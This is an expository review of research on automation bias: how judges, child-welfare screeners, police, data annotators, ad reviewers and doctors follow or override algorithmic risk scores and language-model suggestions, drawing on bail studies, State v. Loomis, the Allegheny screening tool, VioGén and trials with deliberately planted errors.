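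In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024), judges facing a contested partisan election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Defendants' misconduct barely changed, and the judges' release decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. Neither information nor anchoring easily explains the temporary shift, because the algorithm gave the same recommendations before and after the vote. Fear of public blame explains it better, but a judge who fears blame has reason to detain high-risk defendants with or without an algorithm, so the pattern does not prove that judges were using the recommendations as cover.

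Hiding the tool's recommendation until the judge has recorded her own decision could reduce anchoring. It would do much less to stop judges from following the recommendation to protect themselves from blame, because a judge can still switch to it once she sees it. Some radiologists in the aneurysm study described the same pressure to protect themselves.

Albright (2023), an earlier draft, reports that lenient recommendations in Kentucky also unintentionally widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical scores, and that some judges followed the recommendations more than others. The same advice can produce unequal results if people are free to choose when to follow it.

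### What happens when judges overrule the tool

In 2003 Virginia introduced a sentencing tool that recommends alternatives to prison for low-risk offenders. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Stevenson and Doleac, who found that judges often went against the tool and that its influence faded over time. Offenders' age, marital status and employment were associated with departures towards leniency, whereas being Black was associated with longer sentences. Stevenson and Doleac estimated that following every recommendation would have shortened sentences and sent fewer people to prison, with slightly more reoffending. This estimate assumes that imprisoned offenders would have reoffended as often as released ones with the same score, and the invented example above shows how that assumption can fail.

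Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that these tools have had at most modest effects on judges and that the evidence doesn't suggest over-reliance. They think the fading influence in Virginia should ease fears of automation bias, and it does count against the idea that judges become steadily more dependent on a tool. The radiologists who used the blood-clot software, by contrast, rejected fewer of its flags over time. One possible reason is that a radiologist can often confirm a flagged clot on the scan, whereas a judge rarely finds out whether a score was right.

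A tool's average effect can be small even when its effect is larger on the cases it gets wrong, as in the X-ray experiment. None of these court studies measures judges' error rates on those cases with and without the tool's advice.

Judges can override a risk score often without catching its errors. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail judges who could override an algorithm. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of these judges made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

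In a hypothetical case, a tool is wrong about 30 of 100 defendants, and a judge overrides 30 of its recommendations at random. She corrects about nine errors and introduces about 21. Her decisions are in one sense independent of the tool, since she does not simply copy it, but she is a poor check on it.

According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the study covered 62 judges, so the successful tenth is about six people. The better judges were less likely to release defendants with aggravating circumstances or charges of violence against an adult. The worse ones were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which does not predict misconduct particularly well. The better judges may have used information in the case file that the algorithm lacked, but the evidence is only suggestive because there were so few of them.

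These findings seem to conflict with the Dane County trial, in which the judge did better than the tool. The tools, courts and measures of error differ, and the PSA recommended cash bail too often, which gave the Dane County judge many errors to avoid. That judge may also have resembled the successful tenth of judges. A court that wants to know whether its judges should defer to a tool would have to test them with that tool.

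### The warnings required by *State v. Loomis*

Wisconsin's Supreme Court used written warnings to address the risk that judges would rely too heavily on risk scores. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also driven the car in a shooting, which he denied. His presentence report included a COMPAS assessment that rated him high on all three of its risk measures. The report also stated that the scores were not meant to decide whether an offender goes to prison or for how long. The sentencing judge still cited the assessment, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, in refusing him probation.

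Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process. Justice Bradley (2016), in *State v. Loomis*, writing for the court, rejected the argument but limited how judges may use the scores. A judge may not use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. They also may not be the deciding factor in whether he can safely remain in the community. The judge must name other factors that independently support the sentence, and any presentence report with a COMPAS assessment must give these cautions:

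- Northpointe treats its method as a trade secret, so the court can't see how COMPAS weighs the factors.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have asked whether COMPAS wrongly rates more minority offenders as high risk.
- COMPAS compares offenders with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin.
- Northpointe designed it for prison and probation decisions, not for sentencing.

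The caution about minority offenders at least suggests which scores may be too high. The others are general warnings that apply to every score.

The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the sentencing judge later said it would have been exactly the same without COMPAS. The judge may well have been right, but a person cannot reliably know that about a single decision. In Dane County, researchers detected the PSA's influence only by comparing hundreds of cases with and without it. The duty to name independent reasons has a similar weakness, because a judge who has seen a high score may find it easier to think of reasons that agree with it.

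Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it, though a transcript would rarely show which a judge had done. Justice Abrahamson complained that the court did not understand the tool. The justices had repeatedly asked the lawyers on both sides how COMPAS worked and got few answers, and the court had refused Northpointe's request to file a brief.

*Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations* (Engel and Grgić-Hlača, 2021) tested the court's warnings on 878 Americans who had served on juries or had similar jury experience. Participants judged 50 real past cases in which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended within two years. According to Max Planck Law's summary, the warnings changed participants' risk estimates and their confidence, but not their bail decisions. Participants also did not get better at identifying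 the people who reoffended.

Putting the warnings in plainer language and adding information about the tool's low accuracy made almost no difference. The warnings also didn't change decisions when participants saw the machine's prediction before deciding on their own. This makes it less likely that the warnings failed only because people were sticking to their first answer.

The researchers then gave participants feedback and paid them for correct answers, which had a small effect. When they also added strong graphical warnings, participants followed the advice significantly less often, but mostly when it was closer to the truth. Professional judges might respond differently, since they see far more cases and have to give reasons for their decisions. The experiment is still a reason not to assume that Wisconsin's written cautions protect defendants from a wrong score.

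## Caseworkers, officials and police shown a risk score

Researchers can rarely show that a particular risk score was wrong when a judge saw it. They could in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a software fault caused child-welfare workers to see scores that their tool should not have produced.

### The hotline in Allegheny County

Allegheny County runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. The law requires an investigation for some allegations, such as sexual abuse, but for many others staff decide whether to investigate the family. In August 2016 the county gave staff the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which calculates a risk score from county records on child welfare, criminal justice, public benefits and mental health services.

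One model in the tool predicts whether someone will report the child again within two years if the county does not investigate. Another predicts whether the county will place the child in foster care within two years if it does investigate. Each model scores every child in the report from 1 to 20, and staff see only the highest score. If any child's foster care score is 18 or more, the tool labels the report a "mandatory screen-in", and staff need a supervisor's approval to close it without an investigation.

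According to *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022), a caseworker takes the call, looks up the family's records, judges the danger to the children and makes a recommendation before running the tool. A supervisor then reads the caseworker's report together with the score and makes the final decision. The caseworker therefore does something close to two-step reading, while the supervisor does concurrent reading with a colleague's opinion beside the score. The tool may still influence the caseworker's first judgment, since staff learn to guess its output. One caseworker told the researchers that a family's score was going to be high before running the tool, which then gave a 20.

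### A fault that showed workers the wrong scores

For the tool's first 17 months, faulty database queries replaced some of its inputs with zeros, so the calculation could omit parts of a family's history. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones the workers had seen. Most of the scores shown were right or nearly right, but some were far off. The analysis covered 11,802 reports on which workers had a choice.

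| Reports | Share that staff investigated |
|---|---|
| All reports, before and after the tool arrived | about 45% |
| Should carry the mandatory label, before the tool | 58% |
| Should carry the mandatory label, after the tool | 71% |
| Shown with the mandatory label | 66% |
| Shown with the mandatory label by mistake | 57% |
| Shown a score of 11–15 that was too low | almost 60% |
| Shown a score of 11–15 that was correct or too high | about 30% |

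Staff followed the tool only in part. They investigated as many reports as before but shifted towards those with high scores. When two reports showed the same middling score, staff were about twice as likely to investigate the one whose score should have been higher. Among reports that should have carried the mandatory label, they investigated about the same share whatever score the screen showed, even when the foster care score was more than 12 points too low. By contrast, breast radiologists reading mammograms without marks did much worse on the cancers the AI had missed.

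The workers were worse at resisting scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of the reports that the tool had wrongly labelled mandatory, and outside the top scores they treated overestimated reports much like correctly scored ones. The label's effect depends on what they would have done without it. It was 12 percentage points if they would have investigated 45% of these reports, the average for all reports, and zero if the cases were worrying enough that they would have investigated 57% anyway.

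There is some outside evidence that the workers were right to distrust the low scores. After an investigation, a social worker decides whether to open a case for the family. Among investigated reports with a shown score of 11 to 15, social workers opened cases for more than half of those whose shown score was too low and for about 15% of the others.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why staff noticed the fault. Staff had heard the call, which the tool had not used, and they had time to look in the county's records, where the missing history was still visible. They had also learned the job before the tool existed, so they knew how to read the records themselves. The tool gave only a number. Listing its inputs might have exposed the fault, but it might also have persuaded staff that they didn't need to check the records.

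This is the best evidence in the literature that people at work can catch a machine's errors, and it comes from real decisions about families. But the errors were unusual. An AI tends to miss the cancers that radiologists also find hard, whereas these errors came from a failed database query, which has nothing to do with how hard a case is. Many of the wrongly scored families were therefore presumably as easy to judge as any others. The fault tested only whether staff could spot a broken calculation when the correct inputs were in front of them, not whether they could spot a properly calculated score that was wrong about the family.

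The recalculated scores may also make the workers seem better at catching errors than they were. De-Arteaga and colleagues computed these scores afterwards, and information about a family, such as who is listed as the perpetrator, can change as a case develops. If an investigation adds to the file, the investigated families may have received higher scores than the information available on the day justified. The researchers think these changes mattered much less than the fault. Still, staff investigated about 70% of the families whose high risk the fault had hidden, compared with 58% of similar families before the tool was introduced. A wrongly low score is very unlikely to have made staff more suspicious, so something besides their alertness probably contributed to the higher rate.

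### Overruling a score that was calculated correctly

Cheng and colleagues asked what would have happened if the county had let the tool decide alone and investigated every child with a score of 15 or more. Shortly before the paper came out in spring 2022, the county told them they had used the wrong data. The team reran the analysis and published the corrected figures in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022).

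| Who decided | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The workers' overrides kept the racial gap far below what the tool alone would have produced, and almost exactly where it had been before the tool was introduced. The tool's gap is larger partly because the cut-off of 15 would have sent investigators to 58% of all children, many more than the workers chose to investigate. But a much stricter rule, investigating only the children with the mandatory label, would still have produced a gap of nearly 12 points.

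It is unclear whether the overrides made decisions more accurate. In the first analysis, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children and the workers using it for 46.5%. With the corrected data, the tool was right for 48.4% and the workers for 50.4%, and Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion from the comparison. As with bail, the decision also affects the outcome that researchers use to judge it.

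The researchers observed and interviewed nine caseworkers and four supervisors in July 2021 to learn why they disagreed with the tool. Staff said it didn't properly account for the allegation itself. They also thought it scored poor families too high because using public services leaves more records than using private insurance. In the case with the score of 20, the child was already in custody, so the caseworker saw no use in an investigation. In another case, a family with four children scored 11, but the caseworker recommended investigating because of the combination of alleged drug use, young children, earlier truancy and untreated dental problems.

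These workers were using information the tool did not have, which is necessary for checking it. Some were also correcting for a bias they believed, perhaps mistakenly, that it had. According to the county's documentation, receiving public benefits lowered the score for 45% of families.

### Following advice that fits a stereotype

People can also follow a score selectively, accepting it when it fits a stereotype about the person concerned and discounting it when it doesn't. This is called selective adherence. Suppose a tool wrongly gives a poor rating to ten people in each of two groups. If officials accept eight of the wrong ratings in one group and five in the other, their decisions will harm more people in the first group, even though the tool made the same number of errors in both.

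Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, who study public administration, tested for this in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants judged teachers using a prediction of each teacher's performance that other evidence contradicted. Some were told the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. In the first experiment, with 605 participants, people were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The second experiment, with 904 participants, had the same result. It also varied the teacher's ethnic background, and participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert.

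The 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment also showed no special deference to the algorithm, but they did not show selective adherence either. The experiment took place shortly after a national scandal over childcare benefits, in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm. The researchers suspect that the scandal had made officials more careful, but they could not test this because they had no comparable group of civil servants from before it.

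The finding of no automation bias means only that a machine's advice swayed people no more than an expert's did. Both kinds of advice may have swayed people against the other evidence, which is the effect most of the medical studies measure as automation bias. Testing for this would have required a group that saw the evidence without a prediction.

In an experiment with a mock predictive policing system, Dutch police officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition, according to *'Just like I thought'*. Explanations did not affect their trust. Officers who respond this way will reject an AI's error when it conflicts with their own view, but will accept an error they share and become more confident in it.

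A risk score can also make workers rely less on stereotypes. *Better Together* (2025), a field experiment in US child protection, found that giving workers a score reduced the racial gap in investigations of low-scoring children. It suggests this is because workers without a score may judge a child by their general impression of the child's racial group, whereas a low score prompts them to compare a Black child with other low-risk children.

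### Grading the danger to victims in Spain

Spanish police have used a tool called VioGén since 2007 to assess how likely a man is to attack the same victim of domestic violence again. *Machine learning for risk assessment in gender-based crime* (2021) explains that an officer fills in a detailed form about the assault, and the system grades the risk on five levels, from "not appreciated" (often translated as negligible) to "extreme". The grade covers further violence of any severity, not specifically the risk that he will kill her. It guides the protection she gets, which ranges from periodic checks to jailing him.

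Officers may raise the grade by hand but rarely do. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprinted New York Times investigation, cites officials as saying that police accept the grade about 95% of the time. The Markup's *Police are looking to algorithms to predict domestic violence* (2022) gives the same figure from an external audit by the Spanish organisation Eticas, but notes that Eticas had limited data.

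In 2022 in Madrid, VioGén, Spain's risk assessment system for domestic violence, graded the risk to Lobna Hemid as low. Techdirt's *Spain Is Using AI For Domestic Violence Risk Assessment* (2024) recounts that the police accepted the grade and she went home without further protection. Her husband left jail the next day and killed her seven weeks later. By government figures, current or former partners have killed at least 247 women whom VioGén had assessed. The Star reports that in a judicial review of 98 of these killings, 55 of the women had been graded negligible or low risk. About 8% of all women graded negligible, and 14% of those graded low, reported further harm.

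These figures show that the grades miss many women in danger, but the grades may still be useful. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* reports that only 3% of women were graded medium or above. If the same held for the women in the judicial review, that 3% would account for 43 of the 98 killings, and a woman graded medium or above would have been roughly 25 times as likely to be killed as one graded lower. The sources and years differ, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but it suggests why an officer would come to trust the grade. Most of the deaths can still fall among women with low grades because there are so many more of them.

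The 95% figure doesn't measure automation bias, because nobody knows what grades the officers would have given on their own. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) describes officers trusting the score "despite warning signs", but it relies on earlier reporting and gives no rate. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* says that few police have training in gender-based violence and that some of those without it follow the result blindly. In the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*, Juan Jose Medina, a criminologist at the University of Seville, says there are no studies of how the tool influences police or courts. A judge in the same article says the grade is only one of the things she considers, and that she sometimes issues restraining orders for women graded negligible or low.

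### What the call screeners had

Comparing the two tools suggests which conditions help people to catch a wrong score. Radiologists in the reader studies make a useful third case.

| | Allegheny call screeners | Spanish police officers | Radiologists in reader studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information besides the AI's output | The call itself and the county's records | Mainly the interview, whose answers also produce the grade | Usually only the images the AI has read |
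| Judgment before seeing the output | Caseworker yes, supervisor no | The officer fills in the form but need not grade the risk | Only in two-step reading |
| Authority to override | In both directions, with approval to close a mandatory case | Upwards only | Complete |
| Feedback on errors | Partial, from investigations and repeat reports | Partial, when a woman reports another attack | Usually none |

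Spanish officers had the power to correct the most dangerous errors, and radiologists could overrule every mark, yet both groups often followed the AI's output, so authority can't be the whole explanation. Feedback is not a good explanation either, since the call screeners got only partial feedback and De-Arteaga and colleagues do not list it among their reasons.

Access to separate information fits the evidence better. If a frightened woman leaves something out of her interview, the omission lowers the risk grade and also removes a reason for the officer to question it. The call screeners had another source of information. The chest X-ray experiment also points to this explanation, because patient histories, which the AI had not used, made the radiologists more accurate.

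Time and training may matter as much, but their effects can't be separated using the records. Techdirt reported that police officers were handling about 92,000 active cases, but it is unclear how long they spent on each. The Allegheny workers had worked for years without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether workers hired after the tool was introduced would catch its errors as well as these workers did. The county could find out by having new staff judge some reports without the score and comparing their decisions with those of experienced colleagues.

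## People labelling or checking text with a language model's answer on screen

The call screeners in Allegheny County could catch a wrong score partly because they had heard the call, which the tool did not use. A person checking a language model's work often has no such second source. She reads the same text the model processed, with the model's answer beside it, and any answer she accepts is usually recorded as her own judgment.

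Companies and researchers need large sets of labelled examples, such as comments marked abusive or harmless, to train and test models. In pre-annotation, a model proposes a label for each item, a person confirms or corrects it, and the dataset records the result as a human label. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) write in *Bias in the Loop* that this can cut labelling time from weeks to days. They call accepting a wrong suggestion undercorrection and changing a correct one overcorrection. Undercorrection is a commission error if the reviewer would have labelled the item correctly without the suggestion.

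### How a model's suggestions raise its own score

Suppose a team wants to know how well model A labels 1,000 comments as abusive or harmless. The model is right on 800 of them. Annotators who label the comments without seeing its answers are right 90% of the time, whether or not the model is. With only two possible labels, the model and the annotators agree whenever both are right (720 comments) or both are wrong (20). The model therefore scores 74% against the annotators' labels, below its true accuracy of 80%, because the annotators make mistakes too.

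The team then shows annotators the model's labels. The annotators accept 98% of the right ones (784) and 60% of the wrong ones (120). The model now agrees with the "human" labels on 904 comments and scores 90%, although it hasn't improved. Only 864 of the annotators' labels are correct, down from 900.

These labels also distort the team's comparisons between models. Model B labels 85% of the comments correctly, and its errors are independent of model A's and the annotators'.

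| Invented numbers | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 80% | 85% |
| Score against labels made without suggestions | 74% | 78% |
| Score against labels made by correcting model A | 90% | 75% |

The team would choose the worse model by a wide margin. Labels made without suggestions give scores that are too low, but they rank the two models correctly.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a similar result with real data. In its experiment, 410 online workers labelled excerpts from recorded community conversations, including 200 from New York conversations about vaccines and COVID-19. The New York set had 20 possible labels, such as mistrust of vaccines or the influence of family and friends. Five people judged each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Some groups saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1, and others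 saw none.

The researchers scored the models by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels it finds. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels people made without help and 0.79 against the labels they made with its suggestions on screen. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79.

Assigning five people to each excerpt gave little protection against GPT-4's influence, because all five saw the same suggestions. They unanimously chose only 8% of GPT-4's proposed labels when they worked without suggestions, but 38% when the screen highlighted those labels in advance. Researchers often treat such agreement as a sign of quality, but much of it here came from seeing the same suggestions. As in the JABER model of shared bias, extra reviews of this kind can increase confidence without adding evidence.

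The suggestions also changed what a researcher would conclude about the speakers. Without help, annotators found four excerpts in which someone based a vaccine decision on data. With GPT-4's suggestions listed under the text, they found 19.

The higher numbers could be accurate. Someone choosing among 20 labels can easily overlook one, and a suggestion may have reminded annotators of labels that applied. The unaided annotators also often disagreed with one another, so their labels are a weak standard. But the 0.79 is not a valid measure of the model's accuracy, because the model's suggestions influenced the labels used to score it. A simple check would be to score each model against the labels made with the other model's suggestions. If suggestions merely helped people find the right labels, both models should still do well.

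The workers did not save time with GPT-4's suggestions. They spent an average of 54 seconds on each New York excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with them, though the times with suggestions include answering an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. The workers felt more confident when they had suggestions.

### Checking figures from company reports

Labels for conversations are partly a matter of opinion, but Beck and colleagues chose a task with definite answers. They recruited 2,784 participants online in the United States and showed them ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Beside each table was a figure for a particular year and type of emission, "according to the AI", and participants had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves, basing the errors on the kinds of mistakes language models had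 made on the same task.

The experiment varied three things at random. Half of the participants had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a figure. Half saw three correct figures at the start, and the other half saw three wrong ones. Half could earn a bonus for finishing among the most accurate tenth. The researchers measured performance on the remaining seven tables, four of which had wrong figures.

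Participants who had to supply a correction rejected fewer figures. They accepted more wrong ones, as expected if people avoid extra work, but they also changed fewer right ones. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared after statistical adjustment for participants' characteristics.

Beck and colleagues emphasise the errors that reviewers missed, and they recommend having one group find errors and another correct them. Whether it does harm to have the same reviewers do both depends on how often the AI is wrong. Here it was wrong on 57% of the measured cases, and the extra errors missed roughly cancelled out the needless changes avoided. If the model were usually right, reviewers would have far more correct figures that they could needlessly change, so requiring them to do both should make the final data more accurate. They would still catch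 a smaller share of the model's mistakes.

In the emissions task, neither the three early errors nor the bonus measurably changed how participants treated the later figures. In the mammography experiment with wrong grades, radiologists first saw ten correct suggestions, which may have increased their trust, but the experiment did not vary whether the first suggestions were correct. The emissions result suggests that a few early cases may matter less than one might fear, but it doesn't show what happens after months of good advice.

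Beck and colleagues call attitude to AI the strongest predictor of performance. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered a short survey about their views on AI and automation. Those with a less favourable view accepted fewer wrong figures and were more accurate overall, though they also changed more correct ones. The test favoured sceptics because most of the figures were wrong. If only one figure in 20 had been wrong, the same suspicion could have lowered accuracy.

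Participants caught 82% of errors in which the figure was misspelled, for example with digits confused, and about 77% of those in which it came from the wrong row or column. They caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so this low rate can't be attributed to deference. People who didn't understand the rules would probably have made many of these mistakes alone.

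### Reviewing advertisements made by AI

A model can propose an answer, as in pre-annotation, or list faults for a person to confirm. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the second kind at Anoki, which generates 15-second product advertisements. AI "judges" look for faults in each ad, and one compares the product in every scene with photographs from the seller's catalogue. Reviewers must give each finding a thumbs up or thumbs down, and a thumbs up copies the finding into the reviewer's own answer.

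Five of the company's reviewers checked 120 ads, with 562 scenes, and accepted 75% of the findings about products. In a separate test on 120 scenes from other ads, only 26 of the product judge's 56 flags (46%) were correct. People using four annotator accounts had labelled those scenes before any of the judges existed. Because the two percentages come from different scenes, comparing them doesn't show that the reviewers accepted many false findings.

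An AI judge's flags are right more often when more of the scenes it checks are defective. On the separately labelled scenes, the judge flagged 90% of the defective ones and 33% of the clean ones, or 47% overall. It flagged 70% of the scenes in the reviewers' 120 ads. If its error rates were the same there, about 65% of those scenes were defective and about 84% of its flags were right, so accepting 75% of the flags would not have been too many. If instead only 24% of the scenes were defective, as in the separate set, and the judge had become quicker to flag, about 31% of its flags would have been right. Agarwaal and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the acceptance was over-trust.

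A better test of influence is to compare reviewers who saw the findings with reviewers who didn't. Two people reviewed 60 of the ads without seeing the findings and marked the product as wrong in an average of 26% of scenes. The majority of reviewers who had seen the findings marked it as wrong in 58%.

This comparison rests on very few people. One of the two reviewed the same 60 ads twice, marking 57% of scenes with the findings on screen and 19% two weeks later without them. Fatigue may explain some of the drop, since without the findings this reviewer marked 25% of scenes in the first 20 ads and 12% in the last 20, and spent less and less time on each ad. But even 25% is far below the 61% marked with findings.

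Seeing the findings clearly changed what reviewers recorded, but the change could be for better or worse. The extra marks may be real flaws, since a smeared label or a slightly wrong buckle is easy to miss until someone points it out. The two people who worked without findings agreed with each other only slightly more than chance, so their marks are not a reliable standard. Careful labels for the same 60 ads, made by people who had not seen the findings, would show which extra marks were right.

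The reviewers rejected 153 of the 187 findings from the judge that checked audio for mispronounced words. Only 31% of that judge's flags were correct on lines that people had labelled by ear without seeing its output. A mispronunciation may be easier to verify than a small difference in a product's shape, because the reviewer can play the line again.

### Doctors given wrong advice on purpose

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) is the registered plan for a randomised trial in Pakistan, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. Forty-four doctors each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as their usual resources. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. Other doctors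 graded the reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from.

| | Unaltered advice (22 doctors) | Errors planted in three of six cases (22 doctors) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the gap in reasoning scores was 14 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). Only half the cases contained errors, so the gap on those cases would be about 28 points if the advice on the other cases worked equally well in both groups.

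People were randomly chosen to get the wrong advice, so differences between easy and hard cases can't explain the gap, although they could in the wrong-grade experiment. But no group worked without ChatGPT, so part of the gap comes from the help that right advice gave, as it did in that experiment.

All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. The training did not prevent the loss, and there was no untrained group to show whether it made the loss smaller. The doctors could choose whether to consult the advice, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

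A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tried to help doctors recognise the bad advice. In it, 72 trained doctors diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in the advice for three. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, and a rating and a traffic light for each answer, based on the average judgment of three other kinds of language model. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

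The evidence for the traffic light is stronger than the evidence for general warnings, probably because the light showed doctors which answers to doubt. The trial tested the light and the overall accuracy figure together, so it can't show which of them helped. The planted errors may also have made the light look more useful than it would be in a clinic, because other models can easily flag a mistake that a researcher inserted but may share ChatGPT's own mistakes.

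Unaltered AI advice does not always help doctors either. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning. In a 2026 trial, doctors did better with an AI's first or second opinion than with conventional resources, but not reliably better than the AI alone.

### Whether fluent reasons make a wrong answer more persuasive

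A language model can argue for its answer, while an AI's mark on a mammogram only shows where to look. If the model proposes the wrong diagnosis for a patient with chest pain, it can list the symptoms that fit and leave out the test result that doesn't. The explanation can then mislead a doctor even if every sentence in it is true. She might notice the omission if she checks the reasons, but she might also accept them instead of working out her own.

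Neither of the trials with planted errors compared answers with and without explanations, so they can't show whether the explanations contributed to the harm. A direct test would randomly assign people to see a wrong answer with reasons, the same answer without reasons, or no AI answer. Explanations for image models had mixed results, and *AI Consilium* cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues as evidence that a language model's explanations can influence whether clinicians accept its advice.

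The closest evidence comes from a study in which physicians checked an AI's citations. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians working in dermatology answer 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a language-model system that searches medical texts and cites what it finds. They rated whether each source supported CORA's answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

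| | No citation seemed to support CORA's answer | At least one did |
|---|---|---|
| Physician first wrong, CORA right: physician corrected the answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| Physician first right, CORA wrong: physician kept the right answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

Physicians who had already written down a correct answer gave it up in 15 of 23 cases when they thought a citation supported a wrong one. Writing down an answer first (two-step reading) protected them well only when the sources looked weak.

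The comparison was not randomised, because the physicians' own ratings determined each case's column. A physician who already doubted her answer may have been readier to see support for CORA's, and misleading sources may be more common on hard questions. Chanda and colleagues asked the physicians to judge the sources separately from the answer, but could not ensure that they did. The bottom row also contains only 48 decisions.

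The physicians were mostly sensible to rely on the citations. CORA was right on 93% of the questions where most of the physicians saw a supporting source and on 66% of the others. If the apparent support caused both differences in the table, it led to about 52 extra corrections among the 121 supported decisions in the top row, and about 13 extra losses of correct answers among the 23 in the bottom row. In that case, removing the citations would have made these physicians less accurate overall, although they would have caught more of CORA's errors.
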